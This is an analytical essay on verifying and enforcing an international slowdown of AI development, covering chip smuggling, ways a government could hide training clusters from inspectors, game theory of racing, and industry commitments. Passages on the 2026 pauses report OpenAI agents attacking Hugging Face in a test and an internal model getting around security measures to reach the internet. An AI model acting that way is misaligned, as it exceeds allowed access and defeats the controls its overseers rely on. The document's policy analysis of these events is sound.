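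In a larger case, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of selling about $2.5 billion of servers to a Bangkok company that passed them to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the accused used a hair dryer to peel stickers off real Nvidia equipment and stuck them on dummy servers to fool compliance officers. Officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company had nowhere to put so many servers. Nvidia disputes this. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

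Insiders at the manufacturer may also help smuggle chips. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 advanced servers and called an Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

These cases show that many chips get past today's export controls, but a treaty would operate under better conditions. Selling restricted chips is not a crime inside China, and the present controls rely largely on what buyers tell sellers. Under the treaty, the Chinese government would have to register its chips and admit inspectors. That would help against private smugglers, but much less if the government were cheating. Most of the chips already smuggled would also still exist when the halt began.

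### Watching buildings and power lines

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, and they work well on large sites. A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, usually through tall cooling towers or large chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this equipment is unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

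The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 chips looks like an ordinary business from outside. One program that identifies data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw steady power day and night, unlike most businesses, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of these, inspectors would get 3 to 13 false alarms among the sites above 10 MW and 100 to 300 among all those above 0.1 MW.

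All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. A government could put its cluster underground, disguise it as a factory or run it on a private power plant. The reactors on some warships could power tens of thousands of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that a government could power and cool 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and that satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run had an unexpected interruption about once every three hours, and many common faults need a person to unplug or clean a part. Construction would also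 attract attention, since only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables such a site needs. Teague and colleagues think a government breaking a treaty would be more likely to build underground or in a disguised building on land.

### Checking the sites that inspectors know about

A government could also break the rules inside a declared data centre. The simplest safeguard is to send inspectors, who could count a random sample of chips, install cameras and watch everything that enters or leaves. Arms control offers precedents for each step. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the New START treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year in the United States and Russia, and that nuclear inspectors fit seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The host can refuse to let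 inspectors in, although refusing would itself be a warning.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. Inspectors could rerun random segments of a declared training job to see whether they get the same result, and compare the building's power use with what its declared work should need. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A project could still use a group of 128 chips with slow outside links to answer users' questions, but could not use it efficiently as part of a large training run.

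Another approach is to build the checks into the chips. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several known servers, because the delay limits how far away it can be. It would sign each answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could have another machine at the approved location answer in the chip's place.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that present chips could protect such secrets from a government. They mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore see advantages in separate devices, such as power sensors and taps on network cables, which both sides could examine before installing. These devices measure a chip from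 outside, so its work has to be inferred, with some margin for error, and some of the analysis this requires is still unsolved.

The readiness estimates below come mainly from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which made them in late 2024. They assume that governments would respond as urgently as the United States did after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the paper calls its assumptions very optimistic.

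| Method | What defeats it | Time to put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | False buyers, smuggling, chips sold earlier | Under a year |
| Satellites | Small, underground or disguised sites | Available now |
| Inspectors | Refusal, hidden rooms, doctored logs | Available now, if governments grant access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Small, loyal or closely watched teams | Under a year |
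| Sensors that monitor chips' activity | Workloads designed to look innocent | 1–3 years |
| Location checks using signal delays | Stolen keys, chips that lack the feature | 2–4 years |
| Sealed devices that check a chip's work and can disable it | Secret flaws in the design, chips nobody has found | 2–5 years |

So a coalition could start with low-tech methods, but it would need intrusive access until the better technology was ready. More capable AI could also undermine the verification system. A top intelligence agency might now devote the equivalent of 1,000 people to defeating one safeguard, while a government with AIs as good as human experts could assign 100,000 of them to the same task. Inspectors could use such AIs too, but nobody knows which side would gain more, and hardware is slow to replace once someone has found a flaw in it. These risks are a reason to set up verification before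 anyone has AGI.

### Relying on people to talk

Large AI projects need many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including most of the people who build and maintain data centres. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a forbidden project in a given year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them did. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%.

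A government would choose its most loyal staff, watch them and perhaps threaten their families, so each employee would be less likely to speak out, and their decisions would not be independent. Inspectors could counter this by regularly meeting employees in person, which would give frightened employees a chance to speak. Rewards might also help. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch later received $83 million from an American programme. But as AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who could expose it.

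Spies can work without the suspected country's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on them too. Its members would then have to decide whether to trust evidence from a rival that might not want to reveal how it collected the evidence.

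### Splitting a project across many sites

A cheat could avoid having one conspicuous building by training a model at several sites. Each site would train its own copy on different data, and the sites would regularly combine what their copies had learned. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because chips exchange results constantly, but newer methods let distant sites exchange results less often.

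Google had already trained the first Gemini models across several data centres, though with excellent connections between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted in 2024 that a government could also do this covertly. In its example, a government might split a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would draw about 6 MW, below the level at which satellites reliably find data centres. A government could easily afford the run even if splitting it made it 30% more expensive. By 2025 Baker and colleagues were describing the growing success of decentralised training, and Koopmanschap and Barten now list it among the trends that will make limits harder to enforce. Neither paper reports a frontier model trained secretly across many small sites, so the threat is plausible but unproven.

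Splitting a project across sites also creates more opportunities for discovery. If each of 20 sites has an independent 10% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 88%. With a 2% chance per site, it falls to 33%. More sites mean more staff, deliveries and unusual network traffic. Tracking chips from the factory and encouraging people to report what they know would still work against small sites, so splitting mainly makes satellite images and power records less useful.

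### How a nuclear programme compares

Nuclear programmes produce signals that AI projects don't. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and working with them leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth. Seismic instruments can detect a test explosion from far away. An AI chip looks like any other computer part from a distance, and a training run produces only heat, which millions of ordinary businesses also produce.

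A country with no declared nuclear industry has few good reasons to build centrifuges, while almost every country has good reasons to own computers. Making another bomb also requires more uranium or plutonium, but a group can copy a finished AI model onto ordinary drives, so guarding the original does not account for all the copies.

The most advanced chips are easier to control at the source than nuclear material, because very few companies can make them, while many countries have uranium. If governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would only need to search for hidden chips made before the agreement, and these would gradually fail or become outdated. However, chips that slip out of control are harder to find than nuclear material.

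### From detection to stopping

After finding a hidden project, the coalition would still have to stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when inspectors detect a violation, and Wasil and colleagues leave the response to future work. The time available to respond depends mostly on how long the project still has to run. The table gives the training time for the AGI in the example, which takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train with present methods.

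| Chips | Power | Present methods | Methods ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 40 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 4 years | 5 months |
| 40,000 | 52 MW | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 5 months | 2 weeks |

With present methods, a single site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need at least four years, which gives spies and whistleblowers plenty of time to expose it. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut this to about five months. These figures exclude the time needed to gather chips, prepare the site and run experiments, which would give inspectors longer to find the project.

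Recent smuggling cases suggest that governments can be slow. NDTV Profit dates Lui's alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, about two years before his arrest. In the Super Micro case, the indictment describes servers worth $510 million reaching China in April and May 2025, and charges followed in March 2026. These delays somewhat overstate the problem, because officials usually suspect a crime before they charge anyone, and stopping a training run would not require proof that could stand up in court. But a year's delay would be too long for most of the projects in the right-hand column.

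Once inspectors suspect a hidden project, they must confirm it, governments must agree on a response, and somebody must carry it out. If the host country cooperates, this might take days or weeks, since inspectors could cut the power. A smaller country that refused might hold out for several months under diplomatic and trade pressure. If the host were a nuclear power, the response could take a year or never come. These times are guesses, but the political response could easily take longer than the search.

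Suppose a government spends a year preparing a site for 40,000 chips and another year training a model. If a spy notices the construction after six months, the coalition has 18 months to act, which should be enough against most countries. If the first warning comes from an employee halfway through training, the coalition has six months. With methods ten times as efficient, training takes five weeks and a warning at the halfway point leaves less than three weeks, which is enough only if the host lets inspectors in almost at once. After training finishes, the developers can send copies of the model abroad, and destroying the original cluster will no longer eliminate the model.

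## Whether companies and governments keep to a joint slowdown

A coalition can respond to a warning only if its members act together, but they are also competitors, and each could gain by secretly continuing development while the others held back. In 2026 the leading AI companies partly tested whether they would cooperate. OpenAI paused training, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed a letter about slowing down, and the heads of six companies signed an accord with the American president. But at the start of December, none of the main AI laws in America or Europe limited how fast a company could improve its models.

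### When slowing down pays

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented payoffs, with the first developer's listed first.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Race** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the rival slows, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 3 each, although each would get 8 if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Herd described among AGI owners.

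The payoff of 10 for racing alone assumes that the winner's hurried AGI works. If it has a 40% chance of causing a disaster worth 0 to the winner, racing alone is worth only 6. A developer that believes this would slow down if it were sure that its rival would too. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. With these payoffs, the dilemma becomes an assurance problem once a developer puts the risk above 20%. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible still faces the dilemma, and it will race even if its rival is worried.

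Worried developers may race too, because they can't be sure that others will slow down. In the assurance problem, slowing down is better only if the rival is more than 60% likely to slow down as well. With five rivals, any one of whom could spoil the arrangement, each would have to be about 90% likely to slow down.

Reports can reduce the trust this takes. If a developer would learn of a rival's cheating early enough to get a payoff of 2 instead of 0, it needs only 33% confidence that the rival will keep to the slowdown. Reports can also solve the dilemma. Suppose a cheater gets 10 if nobody notices in time and 3 if the rival finds out and resumes racing. Cheating is then worse than keeping to the slowdown if the chance of timely discovery is above 29%. Reports help only if they arrive before the race is over, because a rival that has already lost can't respond.

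In the original dilemma, an expected penalty of more than 2 for racing makes each developer willing to slow down if the other does. If the expected penalty is more than 3, each slows down whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the actual penalty has to be twice the expected penalty.

### Promises made in advance

OpenAI's 2018 charter includes an unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

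If every trailing company kept such a promise, the leader would have no reason to cut corners. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and it would have to stop competing just when AGI was nearest. In November 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as wanting an industry in which many companies can succeed, which is a different aim from joining whichever project is safest.

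In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had been willing to risk the 0 in the table, and now it was not. It no longer promised to pause in a close race, when a pause matters most for safety.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in June it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This reasoning fits an assurance problem, in which each developer is willing to slow down if it is confident that the others will too.

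Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software engineer, calls Anthropic's offer a pledge the company will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. Making the offer did require almost nothing of Anthropic, but it could still be useful. If every leading company made the same offer and they could check on each other, slowing down would become the best choice for all of them. The companies would have to spend resources on building the means of checking.

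Without it, appeals have achieved little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, asked all AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which is that a pause would have gained them little because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

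### From the July letter to the September pauses

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a vice-president for AI safety at Google. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

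The signatories asked for the option of a slowdown but didn't commit anyone to one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help make it common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge has some value in an assurance problem, where a company may race only because it doesn't know that its rivals are worried too. But most signatories don't decide what their companies build.

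On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for the industry to slow down. In January, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he had said flatly that others would go ahead regardless. His two reasons for slowing down now were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

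He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, endorsed the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Mowshowitz later wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both companies had let evaluators in but not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, rivals' reluctance to show each other their work has hampered even the easiest of the three steps.

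OpenAI had meanwhile slowed down on its own. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some of its training. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security measures and reached the internet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

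A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not have paused. OpenAI most likely did so because the incidents had made racing less attractive to it in particular, since another attack could bring lawsuits or new regulation. The pauses therefore show that a company will stop to repair a system that has already caused trouble, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

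OpenAI was also under more outside pressure than its rivals. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that state attorneys general had obtained commitments about these safety decisions, and that OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept control of those decisions. The commitments bind only OpenAI and can't make other companies slow down.

### The White House accord

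On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

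The accord's audits would do little to help rivals trust each other. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The quoted text does not require them to report to a competitor or a regulator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits while working to very different standards.

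The accord also includes no provision for slowing down. It makes each company responsible for its own technology, whereas a joint slowdown would make each company's pace depend on the others'. The accord could still lead to a slowdown, since the companies agreed to meet to set common standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law.

All six companies are American, and one makes chips rather than competing to build the best model. No Chinese developer signed, although Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. Even if every signatory kept the accord, it would cover most of the likely first builders of AGI but few of those who might follow.

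### What the companies proposed on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned from voluntary promises to law, proposing that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a check on the pace of the most advanced models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, a regulator could block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor.

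Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The answer matters to a coalition because inspections might win Amodei over if he objects only to pausing alone, but no assurance that others had stopped would persuade him if he would still rather have the benefits of AI sooner.

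Separately, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic lost less ground than these fractions suggest, because it continued smaller-scale research during the delay.

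A delay of this size also does little to slow overall progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company stopped this work for six weeks of the year and kept that speed for the rest, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as it did a year earlier.

The waiting period could matter more if it became law. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 120 days and can't start on the next until the wait is over. Anthropic's rule would lengthen the cycle to 134 days, while the legal rule would lengthen it to 180 to 210 days. These are upper limits, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

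Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training or will see when it begins. This is a fair criticism of the delay as a signal, because rivals can't reward restraint without observing it. Anthropic's share prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new models, including two released on 9 November.

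Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster, but the rise doesn't show that they reward safety, because a major stock index added the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

OpenAI published its own essay a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and loosening the limits as safety methods improved. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting with the ability to monitor what their models do. The same rules would apply to every laboratory, so that careful ones didn't fall behind.

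OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. It promised to publish its own figures although they are commercially sensitive. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates them with private code, so outsiders can't verify them. The essay doesn't say who would check that companies kept to the limits, or what would happen to one that didn't.

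OpenAI's leaders had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, with an international inspectorate to enforce it. Three and a half years later, the industry had no such inspectorate and no agreed way to measure the rate.

The essays differ most over penalties. OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies, which could work if they face an assurance problem, meaning that each is worried enough to slow down if the others do. Amodei wants a law, which would also restrain companies that are less worried. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he says that one company going back on a voluntary commitment is enough to endanger the public. If he is right, an American law has the same weakness, because one foreign company outside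 its reach could also endanger the public.

### Whether companies may legally agree to slow down

American competition law may forbid the agreement OpenAI has in mind. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that the classic example is a deal between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, a deal between competitors to stop developing and selling products.

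The legal risk of a joint pause depends on how the companies arrange it. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a company pause work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other companies then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. The risk is much greater if they all sign a contract, and somewhere in between if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor.

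Felstead's most important point is that notification, verification and penalties for defecting would make a pause hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. The same features solve the dilemma in the payoff table.

A safety defence against an antitrust claim might also fail. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might treat the risk of a worldwide catastrophe differently, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation and, if it lost, could owe three times the damage it caused.

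Many people think AI companies exaggerate how much antitrust law keeps them from cooperating on safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and had already been talking with them for weeks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

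OpenAI's lobbyist and Felstead are partly talking about different activities, and the lobbyist could be right about sharing information while Felstead is right about pausing development. In 2014 the antitrust authorities said that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, and they would probably treat warnings about dangerous AI behaviour in the same way. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this guidance doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them.

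Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Felstead would prefer a law requiring companies to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring. Such a law would also supply the penalties, but he thinks it is unlikely in the near term.

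### The charge that safety rules protect the leaders

Critics also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, meaning that market leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing this through "fear-mongering". Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about the proposed waiver, arguing that if AI is as consequential as the companies say, a few of them should not be writing its rules.

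Reed Albergotti, who reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. But a sincere company can still write rules that suit it. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* says the bill would let the government block a release only if the model threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge, and no other agency could stop a release.

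A leading company could easily accept those terms, which gives the critics some support. But Anthropic says its proposals exempt small companies. A post archived by The Code gives the example of SB 53, a California law that Anthropic backed, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. A rule that burdens only the largest developers does little to keep small ones out of the market.

But as training gets cheaper, an exempt company could eventually build, outside the coalition's rules, what only the largest companies can build now. Applying the rules to every company would prevent this, but it would invite accusations of regulatory capture. Basing the threshold on what a model can do, as Amodei's fifth principle would, solves part of this problem, as long as somebody tests the small companies' models.

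### Washington and Beijing

Trump refused a slowdown in September. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump has also argued that strict rules could let China catch up. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

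The Chinese government had reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wants to negotiate with China while blocking its purchases of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off its remote access to data centres. He says this would preserve the American lead and so give companies room to be careful. A Chinese official could easily see it as a request that China stay behind.

An equal slowdown favours whoever is ahead, even without export controls. If China is six months behind and both countries halve their speed, China will need twelve months to reach the level the United States has today. Amodei similarly says, from the American side, that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. A longer lead would help a coalition that excluded China, but under an agreement that included China, the United States might have to offer something in return,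 such as access to chips.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei described several possible agreements. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release. A speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent.

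The US and Chinese governments have started with something weaker than any of these measures. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

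### What the commitments cost

The table compares the main steps of 2026 by what they cost the companies and what would make a company keep to them.

| Step | Cost to the companies | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Almost nothing | Nothing; it was a request to the government |
| OpenAI's pauses | Lost weeks of work on its best models | Its own decision, and some commitments to attorneys general |
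| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy | A public promise |
| White House accord | Audits and extra staff | Reputation |
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks, partly offset by other research | Its own decision |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Up to two weeks per frontier model | Its own decision |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Publication of sensitive figures so far | Nothing yet |

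Companies made their largest sacrifices individually, through steps that each can reverse. The steps they took together required little sacrifice. A prisoner's dilemma would produce this pattern, but so would an assurance problem in which no one could yet check what the others were doing.

Google's example suggests that the endorsements were weak as a joint commitment. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI work, supported Amodei's call in September. Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to the whole idea. The releases don't prove that Google sped up, since it may have trained the models earlier, but they gave outsiders no sign that it had slowed down.

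The incidents changed behaviour, mostly at the company that had them. OpenAI stopped twice after its own agents misbehaved. Amodei urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Anthropic's delay came closest to doing so, although he said no incident had prompted it. After a frightening accident, a coalition might have a few weeks in which companies would accept limits they had refused before. It could use that time only if it had already worked out the limits and how to check them.

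Some critics think even Amodei's full programme would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Unlike the voluntary steps, a ban would carry penalties, but they would apply only in the United States.

### Two arms-control treaties

Two earlier treaties to restrain dangerous technologies show how much compliance depends on checking. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, six states probably had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Israel. In the 58 years since, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built them, and South Africa has given them up, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states.

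New nuclear states appeared about once every four years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and about once every fourteen years afterwards. The treaty was only part of the reason, because the superpowers also protected their allies and put pressure on countries that tried to build a bomb. Still, President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked best where neighbours had an assurance problem, meaning each would forgo the bomb if it could trust the other to do the same. Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and neither wanted an arms race. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's sites, and neither built a bomb. The treaty worked badly where a government wanted the weapon whatever its neighbours did. Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors visited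 its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing the convention, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme.

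Western governments had suspicions about the Soviet programme, but they first got a detailed account from a senior insider in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. This should lower expectations of whistleblowers. If an average of 10,000 people worked on the programme over the previous fifteen years, there was one such defector in 150,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 300 staff would have only a 0.2% chance of being exposed each year, compared with 95% if each employee had a 1% chance of speaking out that year. AI researchers can usually travel and change jobs more freely than Soviet scientists could, so the true chance in most countries should be well above 0.2%.

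The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, wrote that until he toured the old American sites in 1991, he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing. The Soviet Union did not restrain its own programme in return, partly because nobody on the Soviet side could see that the Americans had stopped.

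The promises that AI companies made in 2026 are closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because no inspector reports to the other parties. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would have inspectors, but its Council, like the Security Council, would give the strongest members a veto. Even matching the nuclear treaty's record would not be enough to prevent unaligned AGI. Four more states have acquired nuclear weapons in the 58 years since that treaty opened for signature, which is slow for a weapon that governments have been able to deter each other from using. But a coalition against unaligned AGI would fail if even one were built, and on the nuclear timeline that would have happened after six years, when India tested its first bomb in 1974.
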